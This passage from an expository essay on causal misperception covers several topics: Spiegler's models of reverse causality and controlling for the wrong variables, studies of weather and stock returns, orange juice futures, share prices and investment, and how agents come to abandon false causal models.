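| λ = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
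| λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When γ and λ are both zero, the agent is a spectator whose action affects neither variable. In that case, if τ is 1, it reacts to θ half as much as it should and loses a quarter of σ_θ². When λ is 1, the agent is an actor whose influence on the indicator fully offsets the outcome's influence on it, and the agent loses nothing.

With λ = 1, the indicator is x − a + η, the gap between outcome and action plus noise. If the agent matches its action to the expected outcome, that gap is unpredictable from θ. The agent wrongly assumed that the indicator is unrelated to θ, but its own behaviour has made the assumption true. Checking the records for a correlation between θ and y would therefore not expose the mistake. The same check would reveal a problem for a spectator, because θ and y are correlated in that case. The paper concludes that reversing cause and effect may sometimes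 do less harm to people making decisions than to the researchers who study them.

Complete protection requires exactly the right amount of influence, and the paper gives no reason to expect this in most real cases. It also considers only values of λ up to 1. Extending its formula beyond 1 shows that more influence isn't always better. With γ = 0, τ = 1 and λ = 1.5, the agent chooses a = 2θ when it should choose θ. Its loss is σ_θ², four times the spectator's.

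The loss in the main model requires both the reversed arrow and the agent's belief that its own action does not affect the indicator. In a variation of the model, the agent still thinks that the indicator causes the outcome, but it recognises that its action affects the indicator. It then chooses θ / (1 + γ) in personal equilibrium, the same as an agent with the right graph.

### When acting makes the loss larger

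Another variation keeps the belief that y comes from outside but gets the direction of the arrow between y and x right. A public health authority sees the early signs of an outbreak (θ) and chooses how strict its measures should be (a), aiming to match them to the eventual severity of the outbreak (x). Strict measures reduce severity directly, but they also make the public more careless (y), which increases it:

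y = δa + η

x = θ − κa + αy + ε

The authority knows that carelessness spreads disease but does not realise that its own measures encourage it. It chooses θ / (1 + κ), when the best choice is θ / (1 + κ − αδ). Calculated as before, its excess loss is

σ_θ² [αδ / (1 + κ)]²

Here an authority with no influence on public behaviour (δ = 0) loses nothing, and doubling its influence quadruples its loss. For example, if κ is 0.6 and α is 0.8, the loss rises from 1/64 of σ_θ² when δ is 0.25 to 1/16 of σ_θ² when δ is 0.5.

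An agent therefore can't assume that its involvement will protect it. In the inflation example, the action made the indicator behave more like the independent variable the agent believed it to be. The authority's measures have the opposite effect, because carelessness would be independent if the authority did nothing to change it.

### Controlling for the wrong variables

People can also misread a correlation between an action and an outcome, such as the one between taking vitamins and being healthy. The usual remedy is to control for possible common causes, for example by comparing users and non-users of the same age. The journal version of *Behavioral Causal Inference* calculates how much people can lose if they control for the wrong variables and learn from data that their own choices help create.

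In Spiegler's basic model, the outcome is worth between 0 and 1 point, and the action has no effect on it. Each person prefers either to act or not to act, and going against this preference takes away c points, where c is less than 1. Anyone who does so in the hope of a better outcome therefore has a net loss of c.

In the first case, everyone prefers not to act. Suppose the action is a useless but costly health measure, older people are less healthy, and only some people control for age. If most users were young, those who ignored age would think the measure worked and might pay for it.

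But people in the model wouldn't produce such data. Those who control for age find that the measure does nothing, so they never use it. Those who don't control for age make the same choice at every age, because people in the model respond only to the variables they control for. Use therefore doesn't depend on age, so users and non-users have the same average age, and comparing them correctly shows that the measure does nothing, even without controlling for age. As a result, nobody chooses to use the measure, and the loss is zero.

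The argument extends to any number of groups, as long as each group's set of control variables contains the next group's. The group with the largest set controls for everything that could influence anyone's choice. It correctly finds no effect and never acts, so its behaviour can't mislead the others. The group with the next largest set now controls for everything that still matters, and so on down to the group that controls for nothing. Spiegler thinks this ordering is plausible when everyone agrees on which variables are relevant but some people have better access to data.

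The protection can disappear when groups control for different things. Suppose a firm is profitable only if its finances and its technology are both good, and each is good half the time, independently of the other. Half of firms employ an analyst who looks only at finances, and the other half employ one who looks only at technology. Each firm adopts an expensive strategy whenever its analyst sees good conditions, though the strategy has no effect on profits.

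In a hypothetical group of eight firms with good finances, four also have good technology. Those four all adopt the strategy and are all profitable. Among the four with bad technology, the two with financial analysts adopt it and the two with technical analysts don't, and none is profitable. A financial analyst who looks at firms with good finances sees profits at four of the six adopters and neither of the two non-adopters. The strategy seems to raise the chance of profit by two-thirds, so the analyst will recommend it if it costs less than that increase is worth. Technical analysts make the same mistake in reverse, and each group's choices create the misleading evidence that the other relies on.

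In this example, half of all firms adopt the strategy and the average loss is c/2. If finances and technology were both good almost all the time, nearly every firm would adopt it and the average loss could approach c, which is as bad as if the firms' choices had no effect on the data. The firms would be better off if the technical analysts had no data at all, because the sets of control variables would then be ordered and the loss would be zero.

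These are worst cases. When everyone prefers not to act, there is always a personal equilibrium in which nobody acts, whatever variables they control for. The theory does not predict which equilibrium people will reach.

### When preferences vary

If people have different preferences, the action can be correlated with the outcome even when everyone does what they like. In Spiegler's main example, parents wonder whether chess improves children's performance at maths. It doesn't, but the children who like chess are exactly those who are good at maths, and if parents let children choose, those are the children who will play. A parent who takes this as evidence that chess helps will make a reluctant child play, at a loss of c.

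As more parents do this, more of the children who play chess are bad at maths. Let g be the share of children who like chess and r the share of the others whose parents make them play. The chance that a chess player is good at maths is then

g / (g + (1 − g)r)

No child who avoids chess is good at maths, so this is also the apparent benefit of playing. If c is greater than g, the benefit falls until it equals c, when

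r = g(1 − c) / ((1 − g)c)

The average loss is then g(1 − c). With g = 0.2 and c = 0.5, parents force a quarter of reluctant children to play, for an average loss of 0.1. If they all relied on data from when children chose for themselves, they would force every reluctant child to play and lose 0.4. If c is less than g, parents force every reluctant child to play even in personal equilibrium.

Whatever the value of c, the loss in this example can't exceed g(1 − g), which is at most a quarter. The same limit holds for people with ordered sets of control variables, as long as those variables are related to the outcome only through people's preferences. If the sets aren't ordered, the limit rises to g or 1 − g, whichever is larger. The 2023 draft only conjectured that the loss could go no higher, but the journal version proves it.

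| Situation | Largest loss if the sets of control variables are ordered | Largest loss if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same preference | 0 | c |
| Preferences vary and are the only link between the control variables and the outcome | g(1 − g) | g or 1 − g, whichever is larger |
| Preferences vary and the control variables can have their own link to the outcome | Unknown | c |

The c in the right-hand column is the most anyone could lose by always going against their preference. The limits in the middle row apply across all values of c. If the action also has a real benefit that simply adds to the other influences on the outcome, all the limits shrink in proportion to the share of the outcome those other influences determine.

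People who reason well can also protect those who don't. In another of Spiegler's examples, people decide whether to give up extreme sports, which do cause injuries. Young people like these sports more and have fewer injuries for other reasons, so people who ignore age underestimate the danger. Those who control for age give up the sports whether they are young or old, which weakens the correlation that misleads everyone else. If two-thirds of young people like extreme sports and two-thirds of older people don't, the average loss can be as high as 1/6 when nobody controls for age, but no higher than 1/18 when half of people do. Halving the number of people who might make the mistake therefore cuts the largest possible loss by two-thirds.

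Behaviour can also strengthen a false correlation. Oster (2018) studied diet and vitamin supplements and found that different types of people adopt a health behaviour when recommendations about it change. People who already have healthy habits may be the most likely to adopt a behaviour when experts recommend it.

This could matter a lot. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a vitamin does nothing, that half of people have healthy habits, and that 80% of those people are in good health, compared with 40% of everyone else. If a tenth of each group takes the vitamin, users and non-users will be equally healthy. If a recommendation then raises the share of users to half among people with healthy habits, but doesn't change it among everyone else, 73% of users will be in good health, compared with 54% of non-users, so the recommendation itself will have produced a difference that seems to support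 it.

The belief that chess helps with maths has the opposite effect, because it attracts children who are bad at the subject. So whether feedback limits a mistake depends on who acts on the false belief.

### What the protection depends on

The formula for the loss from reverse causality depends on normal data. It assumes that the best estimate of ε is a constant share of the combined disturbance, which is true of normal variables but not in general. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* warns that the same mistakes would be more harmful with other kinds of data. One reason is that the agent's graph shows θ and y as unconnected causes of the outcome, the feature that Spiegler found can bias forecasts when data are not normal. The Dieter's Dilemma and the limits for control variables don't assume normal data.

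All of the results assume that behaviour and data have settled into a stable pattern. Suppose the dieter reviews the evidence once a year and looks only at the past year. If the supplement costs 0.4, the dieter will alternate between a year without it and a year of taking it every day. The average loss is then 0.2 a day, twice the loss in personal equilibrium. A dieter who used the whole record would gradually approach taking it one day in four. Spiegler describes a similar gradual process for the chess example but says it is an open problem how generally such a process leads to equilibrium.

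Even if behaviour does settle, this doesn't protect the people who act first. The first parents to force their children to play chess suffer the full loss, and only later parents see the weaker correlation that results. An agent that relies on a fixed set of old data is never protected. For example, the drug company that relied on old biomarker data could sell its drug for years without changing its estimate of the drug's effect.

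The result also depends on the agent never questioning its graph. In personal equilibrium, the dieter with a supplement that costs 0.4 has plenty of evidence against their graph. They are healthy half the time whether or not they take the supplement. On days when the chemical level is normal, they are always healthy without the supplement but healthy only half the time with it. If the supplement worked only by changing the chemical level, as they believe, those two rates would be equal. Either comparison would be enough to correct the mistake, and the dieter could then stop taking the supplement and lose nothing.

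Spiegler gives two reasons why someone might not make the check. The graph may direct their attention to some correlations and away from others, or the data may be hard to get. Spiegler's working paper develops the second. Suppose some records show supplement use and chemical levels, others show chemical levels and health, and none shows both supplement use and health. A natural way to fill the gaps is to guess each missing value from the chemical level. The completed records will then fit the dieter's graph perfectly, however wrong it is.

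This excuse is more convincing for a company testing a new drug than for someone who knows both what they took and how they felt. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people's choices in laboratory tests moved in the directions that personal equilibrium predicts, but much less than it predicts.

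## What a stock index can and cannot tell the agent who relies on it

In the examples so far, the umbrella agent's index has had whatever link with rain the example required. Economists have measured how real stock indices move with the weather, and the link, if there is one, is far too weak to help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Share prices are much better evidence about the economy, but it is harder to tell whether they only predict economic changes or also help cause them.

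### Sunshine at 26 stock exchanges

Psychologists have found that people in a good mood judge their prospects more favourably and often mistake the source of the mood. Someone who is cheerful because the sun is out might conclude that the economy looks promising and buy shares. In *Good Day Sunshine*, Hirshleifer and Shumway (2001) tested whether this happens widely enough to move whole markets. They compared daily returns on the main share index at 26 exchanges between 1982 and 1997 with cloud cover in each exchange's city, measured from 0 (clear) to 8 (overcast) and averaged between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m.

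Returns and cloud cover both vary with the season, so the season could be a common cause. To remove the season's effect, the researchers subtracted the city's average cloud cover for that week of the year from each day's cloud cover. Share prices can't affect the clouds, so if the remaining association isn't luck, the most plausible explanation is that the weather affects the market.

Across all the cities combined, returns were 0.011 percentage points lower for each extra point of cloud cover, or about 0.09 points lower on an overcast day than on a clear one. That is almost as much as the indices gained on an average day, but only about 5% of the standard deviation of daily returns, which was 1.58 points. Cloud cover explained 0.02% of the variation in returns. The effect was hard to see in single cities. Eighteen of the 26 had a slope in the expected direction, and only four of those slopes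 were statistically significant. When the researchers looked only at whether the index rose, 25 of the 26 cities had the expected sign.

For the umbrella agent, rain matters more than cloud. Hirshleifer and Shumway found no clear relation between rain and the size of returns after controlling for cloud cover. Rain was associated with a slightly lower chance that the index would rise, although their abstract describes rain as unrelated to returns.

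A trader could have made a little money by using morning weather to choose stock indices. Hirshleifer and Shumway tested a strategy of buying the indices of cities with clear mornings and betting against those of cities with cloudy ones. Adding this strategy to ordinary holdings, while keeping risk equal to the market's, raised the average yearly return from 28.1% to 32.4%. (The returns are in local currencies, some of which had high inflation.) Trading costs of 0.02% per switch reduced the return to 30.7%. At 0.06%, the strategy's contribution was no longer statistically significant.

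### From the index back to the sky

That trader uses the sky to predict the index. The umbrella agent wants to go the other way, and the reported figures are enough to estimate how far it would get, if the relation is a straight line and the same in every city. The standard deviation of seasonally adjusted cloud cover was 2.19 points, so the correlation between cloud and returns is

−0.011 × 2.19 / 1.58 ≈ −0.015

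When the index does one standard deviation worse than usual, expected cloud cover is about 0.03 points higher on the eight-point scale (0.015 × 2.19).

Estimating the chance of rain from the index requires further assumptions. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, that the index falls on half of days, and that falls are as closely correlated with rain as returns are with cloud. This probably overstates the link with rain, since the market seems to respond mainly to cloud. The chance of rain is then 30.7% after a fall and 29.3% after a rise, compared with the 50% and 10% the agent believed. An umbrella is worth carrying only if the chance of rain is at least 40%, so neither a fall nor a rise justifies one. If the agent carries an umbrella after every fall, it loses 0.47 points a day compared with never carrying one, almost the same as the 0.5 it would lose if the index and the rain were unrelated.

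The index would have to fall by roughly 23% in a day to justify taking the umbrella, because each standard deviation of decline adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of rain. The Dow Jones index fell that far once, on 19 October 1987. But this linear relationship surely doesn't extend to crashes, which have much bigger causes than cloud.

The agent could not have discovered this relation from its own diary either. A correlation of 0.015 typically takes about 17,000 trading days, or nearly 70 years, to reach twice its standard error. Hirshleifer and Shumway could detect it because they had 92,808 observations. A clear pattern seen after a few years in one city is almost certainly due to chance.

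### Does the sunshine effect hold up?

Smith and Zurhellen (2015), in *Sunny Upside?*, tested the link between cloud cover and stock returns in New York from 1948 to 2013. They used the same method as the original study but added 34 years before its period and 16 after it. They expected the link to disappear in data that nobody had searched before, but it persisted. For a broad index weighted by company size, each additional point of cloud cover was associated with a return 0.0056 points lower.

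After 1997 the effect was not statistically significant, and Smith and Zurhellen suggest that it may have weakened as trading spread out geographically. Their estimates only partly support this. The slope for 1998 to 2013 was −0.0057, almost the same as for the whole period, but the estimate was less precise. On the other hand, the Dow did better on completely clear days than on overcast ones before 1982 and worse after 1997, though the later comparison includes only 61 clear days.

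Other studies of recent data found little evidence that weather affects markets. Mrad, Hamdi and colleagues, in *Do climate risk matter for stock market returns*, found no significant short-run correlation between New York cloudiness and the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2023. Andrikopoulos, Wang and Zheng (2020), in *Is There Still A Weather Anomaly?*, examined share indices and exchange rates in New York and London from 2002 to 2018. Only nine of their 294 weather coefficients were significant, fewer than the 15 or so expected by chance at the 5% level. However, they did not test cloud cover, and they entered each day's lowest, average and highest temperatures together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

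A weak average could also hide strong effects that cancel out. Dong and Tremblay (2019), in *Does the Weather Influence Global Stock Returns?*, analysed 49 countries from 1973 to 2012, grouping them as hot, mild or cold and examining each month separately. Sunshine was associated with higher returns everywhere and in every season. Summer rain was associated with lower returns in cold countries but higher returns in hot ones, where people may welcome the cooler air. If that is right, an agent that moved from Oslo to Singapore would have to reverse its rule about what the index implies about summer rain. But five weather variables, three climates and twelve months allow well over a hundred comparisons, and an explanation based on comfort could fit many different results.

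It is also unclear whose mood is involved. *Rain or Shine* examined six years of individual investors' accounts in five US cities and found that the investors behaved almost the same on cloudy and sunny days. It suggested looking at market-makers, the professionals who quote prices to buyers and sellers. A later study by William Goetzmann and colleagues, described in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Stormy weather*, found that professional investors did become more pessimistic under cloud. The drop in prices was tiny across all shares but as large as 3% among rarely traded ones. The link between weather and mood is open to doubt too, since the research blog Data Colada cites a study of about a million Americans that found no effect of weather on life satisfaction. That doesn't rule out a brief change of mood, which is all the theory requires.

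### Frost and orange juice

Prices can be good evidence about the weather when traders stand to gain or lose money from it. In *Orange Juice and Weather*, Roll (1984) chose frozen orange juice because more than 98% of US production came from the area around Orlando, Florida, where a single hard freeze can ruin much of the crop. Traders buy and sell futures, which are contracts to deliver juice later at a price agreed now, and that price rises when they expect a freeze to cause a shortage.

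Roll found that orange juice futures prices predicted errors in the official temperature forecasts. Vaughan Williams explains in *Can orange juice help forecast the weather?* that if the price rose during the day's trading, a forecaster could improve on the National Weather Service's forecast by predicting a lower temperature. Over four freezing nights in 1981, the price rose by 40%. Roll told a Florida newspaper that the traders had their own meteorologists and more to gain from an accurate forecast than the weather service did.

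Roll's temperature surprises explained only 1% to 4% of the movement in orange juice futures prices. Several writers on investor psychology later cited this as evidence that prices move for no good reason. In *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?*, Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2005) argued that these writers had misread the result. An unexpected drop from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit does nothing to an orange, but a drop from 30 to 25 is devastating. Fitting one straight line to all the days combines the harmless drops with the damaging ones.

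On days with temperatures around freezing, a simple model that allowed for this explained about half of the variation in returns. Those days made up less than 4.5% of the winter sample but accounted for two-thirds of the winter's price variability. Crop damage was also concentrated in years with a serious freeze, when production was on average 12.7% below the official October forecast, compared with a gap of 1.3% in other years.

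A grower who sees the futures price jump on a cold January afternoon has good reason to protect the trees. A jump in July is more likely to reflect demand or news from Brazil, the other main producer. Selling futures to push the price back down would not help in either case. Approaching cold air causes both the frost and, through traders' forecasts, the rise in price.

Hardly anyone gains by working out how tomorrow's rain will affect a country's shares as a whole, so any information about the weather in a stock index is there by accident.

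### Predicting the economy and driving it

Traders have a reason to forecast company profits, and profits depend on the economy. In *The Stock Market and Investment*, Barro (1989) found that changes in US share prices predicted business investment in samples going back to 1891. Share price changes still predicted investment after he accounted for after-tax profits.

A stock index could predict investment because news about future sales raises share prices at once and investment some months later, in which case the two would have a common cause. Or high share prices could lead companies to invest, by making it cheaper to raise money or by convincing managers that demand will be strong. Shared news more easily explains Barro's finding that Canadian investment followed the US market more closely than it followed the Canadian one, since Canadian managers presumably pay more attention to their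 own companies' shares. Barro considered several explanations for this and found none very convincing.

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, describe the market as a "sideshow" if share prices don't affect the real economy. In that case, wrong prices only let clever investors gain at the expense of foolish ones. But if companies or households respond to prices, investors' moods can change what companies build and how many people they employ. Morck and his colleagues tested how well they could predict companies' investment with and without share prices, and found that share prices added fairly little once they knew a company's sales and cash flow. Blanchard, Rhee and Summers (1990), in *The Stock Market, Profit and Investment*, asked whether managers should follow the market when it disagrees with their own judgment. They looked at most of the twentieth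 century and concluded that managers had mostly not followed it.

Households might respond even if managers don't, because shareholders may spend less when their wealth falls. Central bankers take this seriously. According to NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?*, since 1994 a 10% fall in US share prices has predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points in the Federal Reserve's interest rate at its next meeting.

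A correlation between falling share prices and Fed rate cuts doesn't by itself show that the Fed was reacting to the market, since bad economic news could have caused both. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) therefore examines the documents of the committee that sets the rate. Committee members did discuss the market, and their negative remarks about it predicted cuts. They worried mainly that falling prices would reduce consumer spending, and were less interested in the market as a forecast of the economy. The 2021 journal version reports little evidence that the Fed responded by more than the market's effect on growth expectations would justify. The documents show what policymakers believed about causation, but not whether they were right.

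The distinction matters most when share prices fall for no good reason.

| Why the index and the economy move together | Does a fall that reflects no real news harm the economy? | Would propping up the index help? |
|---|---|---|
| News about the economy affects both | No | No |
| Shareholders spend less when prices fall | Yes | Yes |
| Managers take a fall as bad news about demand | Yes | Only if the fall was a false alarm. Otherwise managers miss a real warning |

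The umbrella agent's policy was useless against rain, but the equivalent policy here, pushing the index back up, could therefore make sense in the second row. In the third row, it could do harm even though prices do influence investment.

### When managers react to noise

To find out whether prices influence companies, researchers need price changes that have nothing to do with business prospects. Sunshine causes such changes, but they are no larger than a few hundredths of a percent. *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault, Frésard and Matray, 2019) uses the larger changes caused by mutual fund withdrawals. When many clients withdraw money from a fund, it has to sell shares whatever its managers think of the companies, and this can temporarily depress the share prices.

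"Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment" (Dessaint et al., 2019) reports that companies cut investment when mutual funds sold shares to meet withdrawals and so lowered the share prices of the companies' competitors. A competitor's low share price doesn't directly make it harder for a company to raise money. The more likely explanation is that managers treated the low prices as bad news about the industry and could not tell that they were noise.

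This is costly, but it doesn't prove the managers made a mistake. The loss defined earlier compares a policy with the best one available on the same information, and a manager who can't identify forced sales may do well to react to some of them. Suppose a price change is the sum of real news and independent noise, and the manager's cost is the square of the error in estimating the news. The table shows the average cost.

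| How the manager uses the price | News has variance 3, noise has variance 1 | News has variance 1, noise has variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 3 | 1 |
| Treats every change as news | 1 | 3 |
| Gives it the best weight | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best weight is the share of the price's variance that comes from news, which is three-quarters in the middle column and one-quarter in the last. In the middle column, a manager who uses the best weight has a loss of zero, but will still respond to a 4% fall caused entirely by forced sales as if it contained 3% of bad news. A manager who treats every price change as entirely news loses 0.25, and one who ignores prices loses 2.25. In the last column, where noise varies more than news, these two losses are reversed.

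To argue that managers should ignore prices, critics need to show that prices contain more noise than news, or that managers give them too much weight. It isn't enough to show that prices contain noise.

### When traders expect a response

Traders can also predict what policymakers will do. The "Fed put" is investors' name for their expectation that the Fed will rescue the market, after the put option, a contract that protects its owner against a fall in price. If traders expect a rescue, bad news lowers prices by less, so prices contain less information about how bad the news was.

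A small model shows how this works. Suppose that without any change in policy, economic activity will differ from its target by θ. Traders know θ but the policymaker doesn't. The policymaker sees only a share price, p, measured relative to its usual level, and adjusts policy in proportion to it, so that activity becomes

y = θ − kp

The number k measures how strongly the policymaker responds. Traders value shares at the activity they expect, which I will write as e. Forced sales and similar accidents then add noise, u, which traders can't foresee. They therefore expect e = θ − ke, which means that

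p = θ / (1 + k) + u

The more strongly the policymaker responds, the less θ moves the price, while the noise stays the same size. Let θ have variance 4 and u variance 1, and suppose the policymaker wants activity to vary as little as possible.

| Strength of response, k | Share of the price's variance due to θ | Variance of activity | Correlation between price and activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 | 0.89 |
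| 0.75 | 57% | 1.87 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 31% | 4.44 | −0.61 |

The price looks like an excellent indicator if the policymaker has always ignored it. If traders did not foresee any response, the policymaker could use the price to cut the variance of activity from 4 to 0.8. Because traders do foresee the response, the policymaker can cut the variance only to 1.87, and a response of 2 is worse than ignoring the price.

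A well-informed policymaker would settle on the row in which k is 1. There, p = θ/2 + u, and the two terms have equal variance, so the best estimate of θ/2 is half the price. The best estimate of θ is therefore the price itself, and the policymaker offsets it one for one. Activity is then θ/2 − u, which is uncorrelated with the price. An economist who checked whether the price forecasts activity would find no relationship and might advise the policymaker to stop watching the price, but ignoring it would double the variance of activity.

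Michael Woodford argued in a 1994 paper that forecasting regressions alone can't show which indicators a central bank should use. An indicator may fail to predict the outcome because the bank is already using it well. One that predicts well may stop doing so when the bank begins to respond to it, which is the problem Goodhart and Lucas described. The umbrella agent could at least tell from the correlation in its diary whether the index could predict rain, but an economist can't judge even an indicator's predictive value this way without knowing how the policymaker has been behaving.

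The table also shows that a policymaker who could promise to respond with a strength of 0.75 would do slightly better than one who responds in whatever way looks best after seeing the price, because the weaker response leaves more information in the price. The promise is hard to keep, since a stronger response looks better once the price is known. Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein similarly found, in a 2015 paper on government intervention, that a government can gain by committing itself in advance. In their setting, the government's use of prices also changes how willing informed traders are to trade.

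In 1997, Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford considered what would happen if a central bank tried to hold private inflation forecasts exactly at its target. If the bank succeeded, the forecasts would never move and so would contain no information, but the bank would need that information to succeed. Bernanke and Woodford showed that such rules may have no consistent outcome, or may have several.

Prices can also become ambiguous without any noise. A bank might be worth 10 if it is sound, 6 if it is weak and 2 if it is failing. A regulator can add 4 to its value, and wants to do so only when the bank is failing. If traders expect this, they will price a failing bank at 6, the same as a weak one, and the regulator can't tell them apart. If it helps every bank priced at 6, weak banks become worth 10 and trade like sound ones, but at that price they get no help and are worth only 6 again. Bond,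 Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed this problem in 2010. The regulator needs some information of its own, though perhaps not much. In this example, being able to tell weak banks from failing ones would be enough.

### What prices are good at pooling

Despite these problems, defenders of market signals have a strong argument, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Useful knowledge about the economy is scattered among millions of people, and no official could collect it all. Anyone who knows something the price doesn't yet reflect can profit by trading on it, which moves the price in the right direction.

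Pooling many traders' estimates, like averaging several indicators of the same goal, largely cancels their separate errors but not the ones they share. Traders may share errors because they read the same newspapers or have the same weather, and the sunshine studies are interesting mainly as evidence of such a shared error. A defender of the index can reply that sunshine accounts for 0.02% of the variation in returns, but Hirshleifer and Shumway point out that it is only one of many things that affect investors' moods.

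Even an accurate stock price doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency*, by Dow and Gorton, models a market in which traders may know things about a company's opportunities that its managers don't. Prices can then guide investment, but only if managers have a reason to use them, such as pay that depends on the future share price.

The case for relying on a price is strongest when traders can profit from knowing the outcome, have separate sources of information about it, and don't expect the person reading the price to change it. The price of orange juice before a freeze meets all three conditions, since no grower can stop the cold. A broad share index meets the first condition for company profits but often fails the third, because central banks respond to it. For rain, it fails the first. Hirshleifer and Shumway estimate that the difference between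 a clear and an overcast day moves the index by only 0.09%, so a trader who knew for certain which was coming tomorrow would have little to gain, even before trading costs.

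## Whether people discover the mistake

In Spiegler's theory, the dieter never questions their causal graph, even though their own records contradict it. Real people sometimes question theirs, so the cost of the mistake depends partly on how long they keep making it despite their experience.

### When feedback fits a false belief

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an agent that can abandon its causal model. The agent considers one or more models and believes each to some degree. It picks an action, sees some of the results and updates its beliefs. If it sees something that none of its models allows, it drops them all and turns to others that it had ruled out.

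In a steady state, an agent takes the action that is best according to its beliefs, and the results leave those beliefs unchanged. The agent then repeats the action forever, whether or not the beliefs are true.

One of their examples is the cobra bounty mentioned earlier. The snake population can be 0, 1 or 2, and each unit subtracts 2 points from the governor's payoff. A bounty subtracts another point if people hunt snakes to claim it. Without a bounty, nobody hunts and the population is 1. The governor expects a bounty to make people hunt, which would reduce the population to 0. But the bounty also makes people breed snakes, which the governor's model leaves out, so the population rises to 2.

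| Policy | Snakes the governor expects | Payoff the governor expects | Actual snakes | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

The governor offers the bounty, sees a population of 2 and can't explain it. In the example, the governor then adopts the true model, withdraws the bounty and gets −2 from then on, which is a steady state. The mistake lost the governor 3 points in one period. This outcome is partly an assumption, since a governor who turned to another wrong model might have raised the bounty.

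Halpern and colleagues contrast the governor with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun won't rise otherwise. If a sunrise is worth 10 points and the ritual subtracts 1, the tribe expects 9 points from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. Skipping it would really give 10, so the tribe loses a point a day. Sleeping in once would expose the mistake, but the tribe is certain of its model, so it sees nothing to learn from trying it.

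The governor's mistake ends because the governor's preferred action has different results under the false model and the true one, whereas the tribe's preferred action has the same result under both. The governor's mistake also causes a larger loss per period, but that isn't why it ends.

The umbrella agent is somewhere in between. Suppose it pushes the index up after every fall, at a penalty of 1 point, and leaves the umbrella at home. It expects rain after a tenth of these pushes, but if the season moves both the index and the weather, it will rain after half of them. Both rain and dry weather are possible on any given day under either model, so an agent that is completely certain of its model and its probabilities will never change its mind.

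An agent with even a little doubt about its own model will usually stop pushing fairly soon. A wet day after a push is five times as likely under a common cause as under the agent's model (0.5 against 0.1), and a dry day is five-ninths as likely (0.5 against 0.9). Ten pushes followed by five wet days and five dry ones therefore shift the odds towards a common cause by a factor of about 165. An agent that began 100 to 1 in favour of its own model would stop after about ten pushes. Each push loses 2 points compared with carrying the umbrella, so it would lose about 20 points in total. Even at a million to one, it would typically stop after fewer than thirty pushes.

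Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent's learning eventually settles down if nothing is random and the true model is among the agent's possible models, including those it would fall back on. With randomness, an agent can keep changing its mind forever. In their example, an agent thinks that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. Whichever action it sticks with for long enough starts to look like the worse one, so it switches, and later switches back. The endless switching is harmless here because the actions are equally good.

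They also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete without knowing what is missing. It might try an unfamiliar action to see what happens. But this is attractive only when familiar actions seem to work poorly, so people who are content with a ritual's results have little reason to skip it.

### Watching an action and choosing it

An agent also needs to distinguish observing an action from choosing it, and people seem able to. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by the psychologists York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman that used two graphs. In one, an action affected an intermediate variable, which affected an outcome. In the other, the intermediate variable caused both the action and the outcome. When participants learned only that someone had taken the action, they judged the intermediate variable equally likely under both graphs. When the person had deliberately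 chosen the action, or someone had forced it on them, participants judged the variable more likely under the graph in which the action caused it. Both answers are correct, because deliberately taking an action can't change the action's own causes.

However, the experimenters supplied the graphs. The umbrella agent would pass this test too, since it reasons correctly from the false belief that the index causes rain. Finding the right graph from data is much harder. In one experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues cite, participants who could intervene freely chose the right one of two three-variable graphs 87% of the time. In another, participants watched a system for 50 trials, chose from five graphs and did no better than chance. People do better when they can intervene, when they can see which event comes first, and when there is little randomness. Someone who watches share prices and the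 weather sees a lot of randomness and can hardly intervene.

After seeing a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, participants often believe that X also affects Z directly. This error could even protect people, as an extra arrow from push to rain protected the umbrella agent in an earlier example.

Choosing between ready-made explanations is easier. In *Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025), participants saw pairs of causal models that recommended different investments, and could check them against the data by choosing from 18 charts of correlations. About three-fifths of participants consistently rejected models that contradicted the data. They mostly looked at whether variables were correlated at all, and rarely at how much the investment paid. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90, made no difference, which suggests that the others lacked ability rather than effort.

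However, the participants knew that they were comparing rival models, whereas the dieter has only one.

### When 80 out of 100 looks better than 16 out of 20

People don't always discover the mistake even when they see the right comparison. In a typical experiment on "illusory correlation", as Ambuehl and colleagues describe it, participants see records of 120 patients. Of the 100 who took a drug, 80 recovered, as did 16 of the 20 who didn't take it. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, but the average participant concludes that the drug works. People tend to associate the common treatment with the common result, and the rare treatment with the rare result. If the groups are a majority and a minority, and the rare result is committing a crime, participants typically infer that minority members are more likely to be criminals.

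Some researchers argue that this apparent error can be reasonable. One argument is that a small group provides less evidence, so people should keep their estimate for it closer to what they expected beforehand. Suppose someone starts out expecting half the patients in each group to recover, as firmly as if they had already seen five out of ten do so. They would estimate a recovery rate of (80 + 5)/(100 + 10), or 77%, with the drug and (16 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 70%, without it.

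| Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Estimated rate with the drug | Estimated rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 160 of 200 | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| 20 of 100 | 4 of 20 | 22.7% | 30.0% |

If recovery is worth 1 point, this person would give up as much as 0.07 points for a useless drug. With ten times as many patients, they would give up only 0.01, so this mistake shrinks with experience. In the last row, where most patients stay ill, the same reasoning makes the drug look harmful.

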